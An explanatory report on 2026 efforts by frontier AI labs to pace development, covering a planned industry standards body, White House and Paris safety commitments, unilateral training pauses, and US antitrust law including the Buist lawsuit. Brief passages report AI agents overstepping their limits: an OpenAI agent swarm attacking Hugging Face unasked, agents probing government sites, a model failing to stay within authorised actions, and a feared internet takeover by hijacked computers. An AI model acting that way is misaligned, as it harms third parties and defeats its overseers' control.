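Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the first public proposal on 14 July, when he called for a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models before release. He had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he claimed that the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed. He had an interest in making his proposal look popular, but Fortune (2026) reported a week later that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had publicly endorsed it.

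The three labs' leaders still disagreed about how much power a regulator should have. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they all wanted the United States to set the terms, with rules only for the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal supervision, but companies would at first submit models to it voluntarily, so it could not immediately stop a competitor that refused to wait.

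On 15 September, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks. If so, the talks had begun by August, before Amodei published the essay that made a slowdown front-page news.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that developers were increasingly using AI to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

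Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. With current models, he argued, researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

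He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support, but he did not want to wait for a law before starting. He wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

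Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis wrote that the direction was right but the details needed work, and pointed readers to his own proposal. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside a company before it releases anything.

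Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. He thought each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Of these four, only Altman matched Anthropic's commitment. The others could agree with Amodei, or disagree with him, without changing anything at their companies.

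### What the companies discussed

Most of the evidence on the record comes from OpenAI. Much of the detail comes from people whom reporters did not name.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The three companies had discussed safety for several weeks by 15 September | Lehane, at a briefing in Washington |
| They were working on a standards body | OpenAI, in a public statement |
| Altman was talking privately to other AI leaders | Altman hinted at this in an interview |
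| Altman told staff that the body could not rely on the US government to lead it | Press reports of internal remarks |
| The companies planned to launch the body without government oversight | Unnamed people, speaking to The Information |
| The companies discussed release dates | No public source |

According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable, the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane did not mention a slowdown, but that is only weak evidence that nobody raised one. He was in Washington to meet lawmakers, and had good reason both to present the industry as cooperative and to avoid mentioning anything that sounded like rivals agreeing to hold back products. According to Business Today, Lehane also said that Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver, which OpenAI thought unnecessary. Anthropic may have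 wanted the waiver so that it could discuss more than standards.

A joint slowdown had been part of the public debate. In July, Hassabis proposed that companies share new models with the standards body 30 days before launch, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Amodei had also called for limits on the rate of progress. There is no public evidence that the three companies negotiated either idea in private.

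Under Hassabis's proposal, examiners could also have inferred a model's approximate release date if a company submitted it 30 days before launch. They would have had to keep that date from the company's competitors, even though those competitors would have helped pay their salaries.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis based his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, the industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

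For a time it seemed the AI version would also have government backing. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model, which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 24 September The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead on their own. They had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

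| | Hassabis's proposal in July | Reported plan in September |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | US-led, with federal oversight | None |
| Testing before release | The body examines models itself | The body sets standards and may also test models |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not among the reported functions |
| Funding | Substantial, mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Launch | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

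The new body would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). ETV Bharat adds that it would turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the White House science office. No other member companies have been named.

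Some people in the industry thought the government's own testing centre lacked the money and expertise to examine the most complex models. An industry-funded body could have both. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis's earlier argument that such a body would need large sums to attract good staff and buy computing power.

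It would be much harder for such a body to enforce its standards. Stan notes that the reports do not explain what enforcement powers it would have. A brokerage firm can lose its business if FINRA expels it, but an AI company that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models. Meta would not have to join at all. The founders could agree to fines by contract, but they would be setting the penalties for their own breaches.

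In early December there was still no reliable report that the body had opened or appointed a chief executive. The companies had until early 2027 to meet their target.

### Three public commitments

While the standards body was still a plan, some of the same companies made three sets of public promises. The promises differ mainly in who can check them and who finds out if a company breaks them.

| | Embedded evaluators | White House accord | Paris call |
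|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 12 September | 29 September | 9 November |
| AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and six others |
| Who checks | Outsiders working inside the company | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a board committee | Independent evaluators, for some tests |
| Deadlines | None announced | 31 December and 31 January | None announced |
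| If a company breaks its promise | Evaluators can report it | The board committee should have it put right | No stated penalty |

Embedded evaluators come closest to giving a rival what it needs to trust a promise. They can see whether staff follow the training and security rules the company publicly describes, and they can examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November.

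A bank supervisor, however, answers to a regulator that can punish the bank. Anthropic's evaluators have no such power, and Anthropic could in principle end the access it has promised to make permanent. Rivals also learn nothing from evaluators who aren't allowed to publish their findings. In early October, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish.

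The White House accord includes Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which were not part of the three-way talks. Trump and six executives signed it at a White House lunch on 29 September. Microsoft's Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. Its internal team and outside auditor are to check that the monitoring works and report to the board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

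Zuckerberg could sign the White House AI accord without changing his mind about coordination. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass their audits and still not know which had the stronger safeguards.

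The deadlines that officials and the companies set on 3 December will make it easier to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditors are examining the right things. Officials and the companies had still not fully defined the "critical areas" that internal controls must cover, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor. The companies may also have to hire auditors before the planned standards body exists to certify them.

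The Paris call came out of a video meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held with about 50 politicians, executives and researchers. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to a Canadian government statement reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The signatories promised to develop a common way to assess risks and to improve early-warning systems. The warnings would cover serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down their models.

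These warnings could reach governments and companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers only its members. The signatories also plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. This would let outsiders compare models, which the White House accord does not do. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

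Google and Meta had not signed when the call was announced, BetaKit reported, and neither had the Chinese or American government, though Bessent had joined the meeting. Of the three companies in the private talks, therefore, only OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early warnings under the call. If a Google model escaped its developers' control, the call would not commit Google to telling the other two, though it could still do so through the Forum.

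### Pauses without an agreement

Several companies slowed some of their work in the same months, but each acted alone. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success, on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

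On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Anthropic had discovered dangerous incidents in its own tests, so although this looks like a response in kind, both companies may have reacted to the same problem.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 23 September, Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly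 in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Shelving a nearly finished model is a bigger sacrifice than any company made over GPT-2 in 2019. But few customers would want to give an agent that ignored their limits access to their computers, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix the model first. The decision does not show that OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model that obeyed its users perfectly.

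Google did not follow OpenAI's example. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Anthropic's proposals. Google said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. It may have had good grounds for thinking its models were safe, since a fault in one company's models does not prove that another's share it. But its releases also filled a gap that OpenAI had left in the market in October.

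In September, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The example partly supports him, because a company that finds a fault can wait without consulting anyone. But it does not address the case of a company that mistakenly concludes nothing is wrong.

Anthropic took its most substantial steps in November. It moved its next training run to January and paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also imposed a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can help develop later models, except in safety work.

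Amodei asked Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed wait. The difference probably reflects how long Anthropic thinks it can wait while its competitors are free to carry on.

Amodei still thinks that acting alone can influence competitors, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, although Altman may have agreed for other reasons. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and it does not show that competitors would copy a practice that costs them months of sales.

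No company is known to have offered to delay a model if a named competitor did the same. Such an offer would have tested the theory of mutual trust much better than these separate pauses did. It would also have been close to an agreement on a release decision.

### Objections from smaller companies, the White House and supporters of a ban

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote on 13 September that AI needed guardrails, and that the dispute was about who wrote them, who could take part and whose interests they protected. The plan reported eleven days later strengthened his case, because three of the largest developers were choosing the head of a body that would set industry standards, and the government would no longer supervise that body.

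The labs could reply that they want rules only for the most powerful models, so most small companies would be unaffected. Lehane argued that it was better for competitors to work together on safety. But Cohere would still have no say in standards that its customers may come to expect. Cohere did sign the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gomez seems to have been willing to share commitments with them when governments took part and other companies could join.

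Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected to the opposite arrangement. After Amodei's November essay, he complained that it discussed at length how to make AI trustworthy but not the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thought that regulating labs with large legal departments would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. Exempting small companies only partly solves this, because a start-up would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. But the same objection applies to a body run by the labs, which would have even less reason to admit newcomers. Le Pogam's point about officials is a good argument for making an agency publish the reasons for its decisions and letting companies challenge those decisions in court.

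Trump at first called warnings about AI "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train most large models, called the predictions of disaster irresponsible and unscientific. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside safety assessments as "pseudoscience". According to Eastland, officials also distrusted many of the assessors because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development.

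The administration conceded part of the labs' case by endorsing outside auditors in the accord, but it did not accept a slowdown and left each company responsible for policing itself. Eastland links the change to public anxiety before the November elections. In one poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter limits on AI.

The administration's supporters have a stronger argument about China. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which he wanted to protect by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. But he hoped to gain a year or two, and he later estimated that the leading American labs were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would use up the lead unless export controls held Chinese developers back by about as much, or China slowed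 down too. A delay of six weeks or a waiting period of 90 days avoids this problem but gives safety researchers much less time.

Other critics thought the companies had promised too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei answered such demands in his November essay by calling a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

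In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make far more powerful systems safe. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its good practices to spread, and that doing so pushes its competitors to build more powerful models as well as to adopt those practices. Dario Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks the influence is worth it. Mowshowitz disagrees because he considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate".

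## What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If a company tells a competitor, "We will hold our model until March if you hold yours," and the competitor agrees, both may have broken the law, even if the models are dangerous. A court can infer an agreement from a private conversation followed by matching behaviour, even if the companies signed nothing.

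Each company is free to wait on its own, so OpenAI ran no risk under Section 1 by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, provided it decided alone. It could also watch Anthropic pause and choose to do the same. American courts call this conscious parallelism and do not treat it by itself as an agreement. Two companies that copy each other's caution, as in the repeated game that Askell and colleagues describe, can stay within the law if they only observe each other. The legal risk begins when they discuss what each will do, which is also how they would clear up the misunderstandings that can end cooperation.

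Company lawyers have good reason to be nervous about the penalties. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges over the worst agreements, and customers who win a lawsuit recover three times their losses.

### Why a delay can count as restricting output

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without asking how much harm they did. These per se violations include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting how much each company produces. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

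Oil companies could limit output by agreeing to pump fewer barrels. An agreement among AI developers to delay models has a similar effect, because customers get fewer new models in a year and keep paying for old ones. Companies also compete on how quickly they improve their products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to slow the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

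AI developers may not help their case much in court by arguing that their delay protects the public, whereas the car makers' alleged delay harmed it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

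That ruling is a serious problem for a joint slowdown, because the main argument for one is that competition makes every company move too fast. This is close to the engineers' argument about price competition. Developers could still argue that a common safety standard gives customers a better product.

No court has decided how to treat an agreement to delay a dangerous AI model. Judges are often reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright, so they might assess this one under the rule of reason.

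### Five exchanges, from a threat indicator to a delay

| What rivals exchange | How a court would probably treat it | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A threat indicator | Lawful | Adding customer lists or business plans |
| A test method | Usually lawful | Using the test to shut out a smaller rival |
| A capability finding | Weighed for its effects, often lawful | Revealing how close a product is to launch |
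| A planned release date | Weighed, and possible evidence of a wider agreement | A rival moving its own date afterwards |
| An agreement to delay | Possibly condemned outright | No end date and no safety task that requires it |

A threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the pattern of requests that someone uses to copy a model. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of such information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, their statement covered technical material, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. In 2015 Congress passed a temporary antitrust exemption for companies that exchange cyber threat indicators for security purposes. Companies take a bigger risk if they also agree on which customers to cut off,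 because a joint refusal to deal can itself violate Section 1.

A shared test method is also fairly safe, because it helps customers compare products and each company still decides what to do with its result. But large companies may write the test to suit themselves. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own supporters, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later refused to shield them from an antitrust claim. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same suspicion if their tests happened to favour their existing systems.

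A finding about a capability is harder to judge, such as a warning from OpenAI to Google that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. The warning would be useful for safety, but Google would also learn something about OpenAI's next product. The law firm's note treats discussions of model capabilities as closer to breaking antitrust law than exchanges about particular flaws and attacks. OpenAI could reduce the risk by describing the test and the result but leaving out the model's name, training cost and launch plans. It could also send the finding only to Google's safety staff, although Google would have to keep them from passing it on.

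A planned release date has less safety value and more commercial value. Suppose OpenAI privately tells Google that it will launch on 10 March, and Google then moves its own launch from February to 12 March. A court could treat the two events as evidence of an agreement, though the exchange is not automatically illegal. A public announcement would carry much less legal risk for OpenAI, since customers can use it to plan their purchases. OpenAI could also give the date to a government reviewer who is forbidden to tell competitors.

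If the two companies agree not to launch before April, they restrict output directly. Their best defence would be that a lawful joint project needed the delay. Suppose both models had found the same flaw in widely used software. An agreement to keep the details secret for 90 days while engineers repaired it would be easy to defend, because it would withhold only a description of one flaw and leave both products on sale. Delaying the models themselves would be much harder to justify, since each company might instead block hacking requests or wait without consulting the other. An open-ended promise to improve the models more slowly would be even harder to justify.

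### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in Northern California. Their only claim is that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing models (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. They also want to represent paying subscribers across the country, but the court has not certified a class.

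The plaintiffs rely on events over about two months:

| Date in 2026 | What the plaintiffs cite | What they say it shows |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google executives sign a statement about competitive pressure, and a working group begins regular meetings | The companies were already coordinating |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for "industry-wide coordination" in his essay | An offer |
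| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse the essay | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | Confirmation |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane of OpenAI says three of the companies have worked together for several weeks | Private talks behind the public statements |

The plaintiffs have not proved these allegations. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that they cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. All their facts come from press reports and named executives' public statements.

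An agreement between rivals can be illegal even if they make it in public. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a public call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. The FTC relied on a different law, one that lets it act even if the rival never accepts, but the case shows that a company can face legal action if its chief executive proposes restraint in public.

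Amodei had written that the US government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs also treat this request as proof that the companies understood their plan as coordination, and Altman's decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. The request is weak evidence by itself, because a careful company might seek reassurance about a lawful plan. If judges gave it much weight, companies would have a reason to avoid asking for waivers.

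Their evidence about motive is better. The alleged July statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". When companies act alike, courts look for signs that each would have been foolish to act alone, which suggests they had an understanding. A slowdown that makes commercial sense only if rivals join in would be such a sign. So the assurance that would give developers reason to trust each other could also help a plaintiff prove that they had agreed.

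### The weak points in the case

The plaintiffs must normally allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible before they can demand internal documents. Similar behaviour alone does not meet this test, which the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007).

Their biggest difficulty is showing what the companies agreed to do. Nobody named a rate of progress, a model or a date. The firmest commitment was Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, who do not necessarily slow anything down. The private talks may have covered only standards and testing, which competitors can usually discuss. A court might decide that several executives had merely expressed the same opinion.

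The case against SpaceXAI is especially weak. Levine names none of its executives among the signatories of the July statement, and Lehane did not name the company as a party to the talks. The main evidence is Musk's three-word endorsement of the essay, and he later doubted that research would slow.

Google also kept releasing new models afterwards, which hardly looks like restraint and makes the plaintiffs' case harder to argue. The plaintiffs could answer that companies often cheat on their agreements, or that Google would have released even more without one. Internal records of changed plans would help them argue this.

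They must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them. They argue that they pay the same price for products that improve more slowly, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber would lose $1 a month, and 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, or $360 million once damages are tripled. But somebody would have to estimate that 5% by working out how good the models would have been without the agreement.

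The plaintiffs concede the effect has not yet reached the products, because development takes months and the alleged agreement dates from September. They say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. The lack of an effect on products so far is less of a problem for their request for a court order, since a plaintiff can seek one to prevent a threatened injury.

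Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that development may need to slow for safety, but call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for AI regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. On this view, the four companies could jointly ask Congress to impose a delay but could not agree among themselves to the same delay.

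### Where the case stands

SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and send the claims against it to arbitration, a private process that many companies require in their customer terms. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November a federal judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision was procedural and does not mean the judge thinks there was an agreement. In early December there was no public report of a ruling on whether the plaintiffs had a valid claim. The court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

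In a separate case, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A California federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dispute concerned a supplier's terms, so it is a poor guide to how a judge will treat an alleged agreement among competitors.

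The companies now face legal pressure to slow down as well. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported that four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. The companies could obey a court order to stop without breaking Section 1, because a judge would have made the decision. But if they negotiated a slowdown among themselves to end the lawsuit, they could face the same accusation as in *Buist*.

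### Amodei's waiver and the officials who doubt it

Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety discussions between companies or at least permit them, though he did not think officials had to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin giving the public more confidence in AI. Lehane also thought an antitrust waiver was unnecessary.

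Amodei's and Lehane's positions are easier to reconcile if Lehane meant only common standards, which the companies could probably discuss under existing law. A waiver would matter for the limits on progress that Amodei also wanted. Lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI might give the same advice about any particular meeting.

Antitrust officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies would use it to keep out competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contained no exception for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered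 a meeting to any leading lab with a specific concern.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the same division under Biden, argued that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption, because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Kanter is right that companies can fix many faults alone. OpenAI, for example, does not need Google's help to fix an agent that ignores its limits. But his argument does not help a company that withholds a dangerous model while a rival prepares to release an equivalent one. He could answer that the government should set a rule for both, which is a good answer if the government acts in time.

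In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a proposed bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate collaboration on AI security risks. They worry that companies may hold back from lawful cooperation because the legal limits are unclear. There is some evidence of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly limited their exchange about distillation for this reason, even though signs of suspicious use are among the safer things for competitors to discuss.

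Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the government provides better leadership. The law firm's note on Mondaq advises companies to define a project narrowly, limit what commercial information they exchange, keep making their own decisions and check whether the arrangement shuts anyone out. In practice, that could mean a written agenda, a lawyer in the room and no discussion of launch dates. These precautions protect an exchange of test methods quite well, but not a meeting held to agree on a delay.

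Outside experts mostly share the officials' view. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One said industries have long used safety as cover for rules that restrict competition. Another thought it dangerous even to let officials weigh competition against safety, because other social goals could then justify other cartels. This expert doubted that the *Professional Engineers* ruling allows such weighing and thought officials lacked the expertise to do it. At least one favoured an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the contributors or say how many there were, so the survey is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure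 of opinion.

### Protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes antitrust protection that would let labs cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. In return, labs that used it would regularly publish the weights of capable models once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

The authors want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. The authors argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open models too irregularly to plan around. Regular releases could also ease Ferguson's fear of a moat by giving smaller companies models to build on.

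Publishing model weights on a fixed schedule would be a strange condition of safety cooperation for a lab that already fears its models are dangerous. The lab could not withdraw the weights if the evaluators had missed something, and the schedule would put pressure on the evaluators to finish on time. The risk would be smaller if the lab published only older models. The best open Chinese models trail the leading closed models by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to UK AI Security Institute figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. An American model no better than those would give attackers little they could not already download.

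### The Banks-Schiff provision

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, tried to pass an antitrust exemption for AI companies as part of the annual defence policy bill. Legislators often attach proposals to this bill that might not pass alone. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier that year. The effort became more important after Amodei's essay.

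A narrow antitrust exemption, limited to security risks, could let companies exchange threat indicators and findings about dangerous capabilities with less fear of a lawsuit. It would not necessarily let them agree on when to release a model. Companies would need explicit protection for agreements on timing, the kind that worries antitrust officials most.

The exemption had not become law by the beginning of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators were still negotiating the defence bill and that a push to restrict chip exports to China had become a prominent part of the talks. There was no public report that the negotiators had agreed on an antitrust exemption. If they leave it out, its supporters will have to try again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January.

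### Guidance that companies can use now

Without an exemption, developers can ask the agencies how they would treat a particular project. The 2014 cybersecurity statement is the closest precedent, and Woodward alluded to it when he discussed cooperation between AI labs. The Justice Department was also reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. A similar statement for AI could cover jailbreaks, warnings about attacks and perhaps findings about dangerous capabilities. If it stayed close to the 2014 text, it would do little to reassure companies that wanted to discuss release dates.

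A Justice Department business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. AI developers could describe a common test for models that attack hospital networks, list who would see the results and promise not to share launch plans. The department normally publishes the request with its answer, so the developers would have to be willing to explain the project in public.

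Developers also once had more general guidance, in guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the FTC and the Justice Department published in 2000. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the affected markets. They took the same approach to joint research if at least three other independent efforts could produce a close substitute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have pointed to Meta, SpaceXAI and a Chinese developer, if those companies' research was close enough to theirs. This protection never covered agreements that courts condemn outright, so it probably would not have covered a joint delay.

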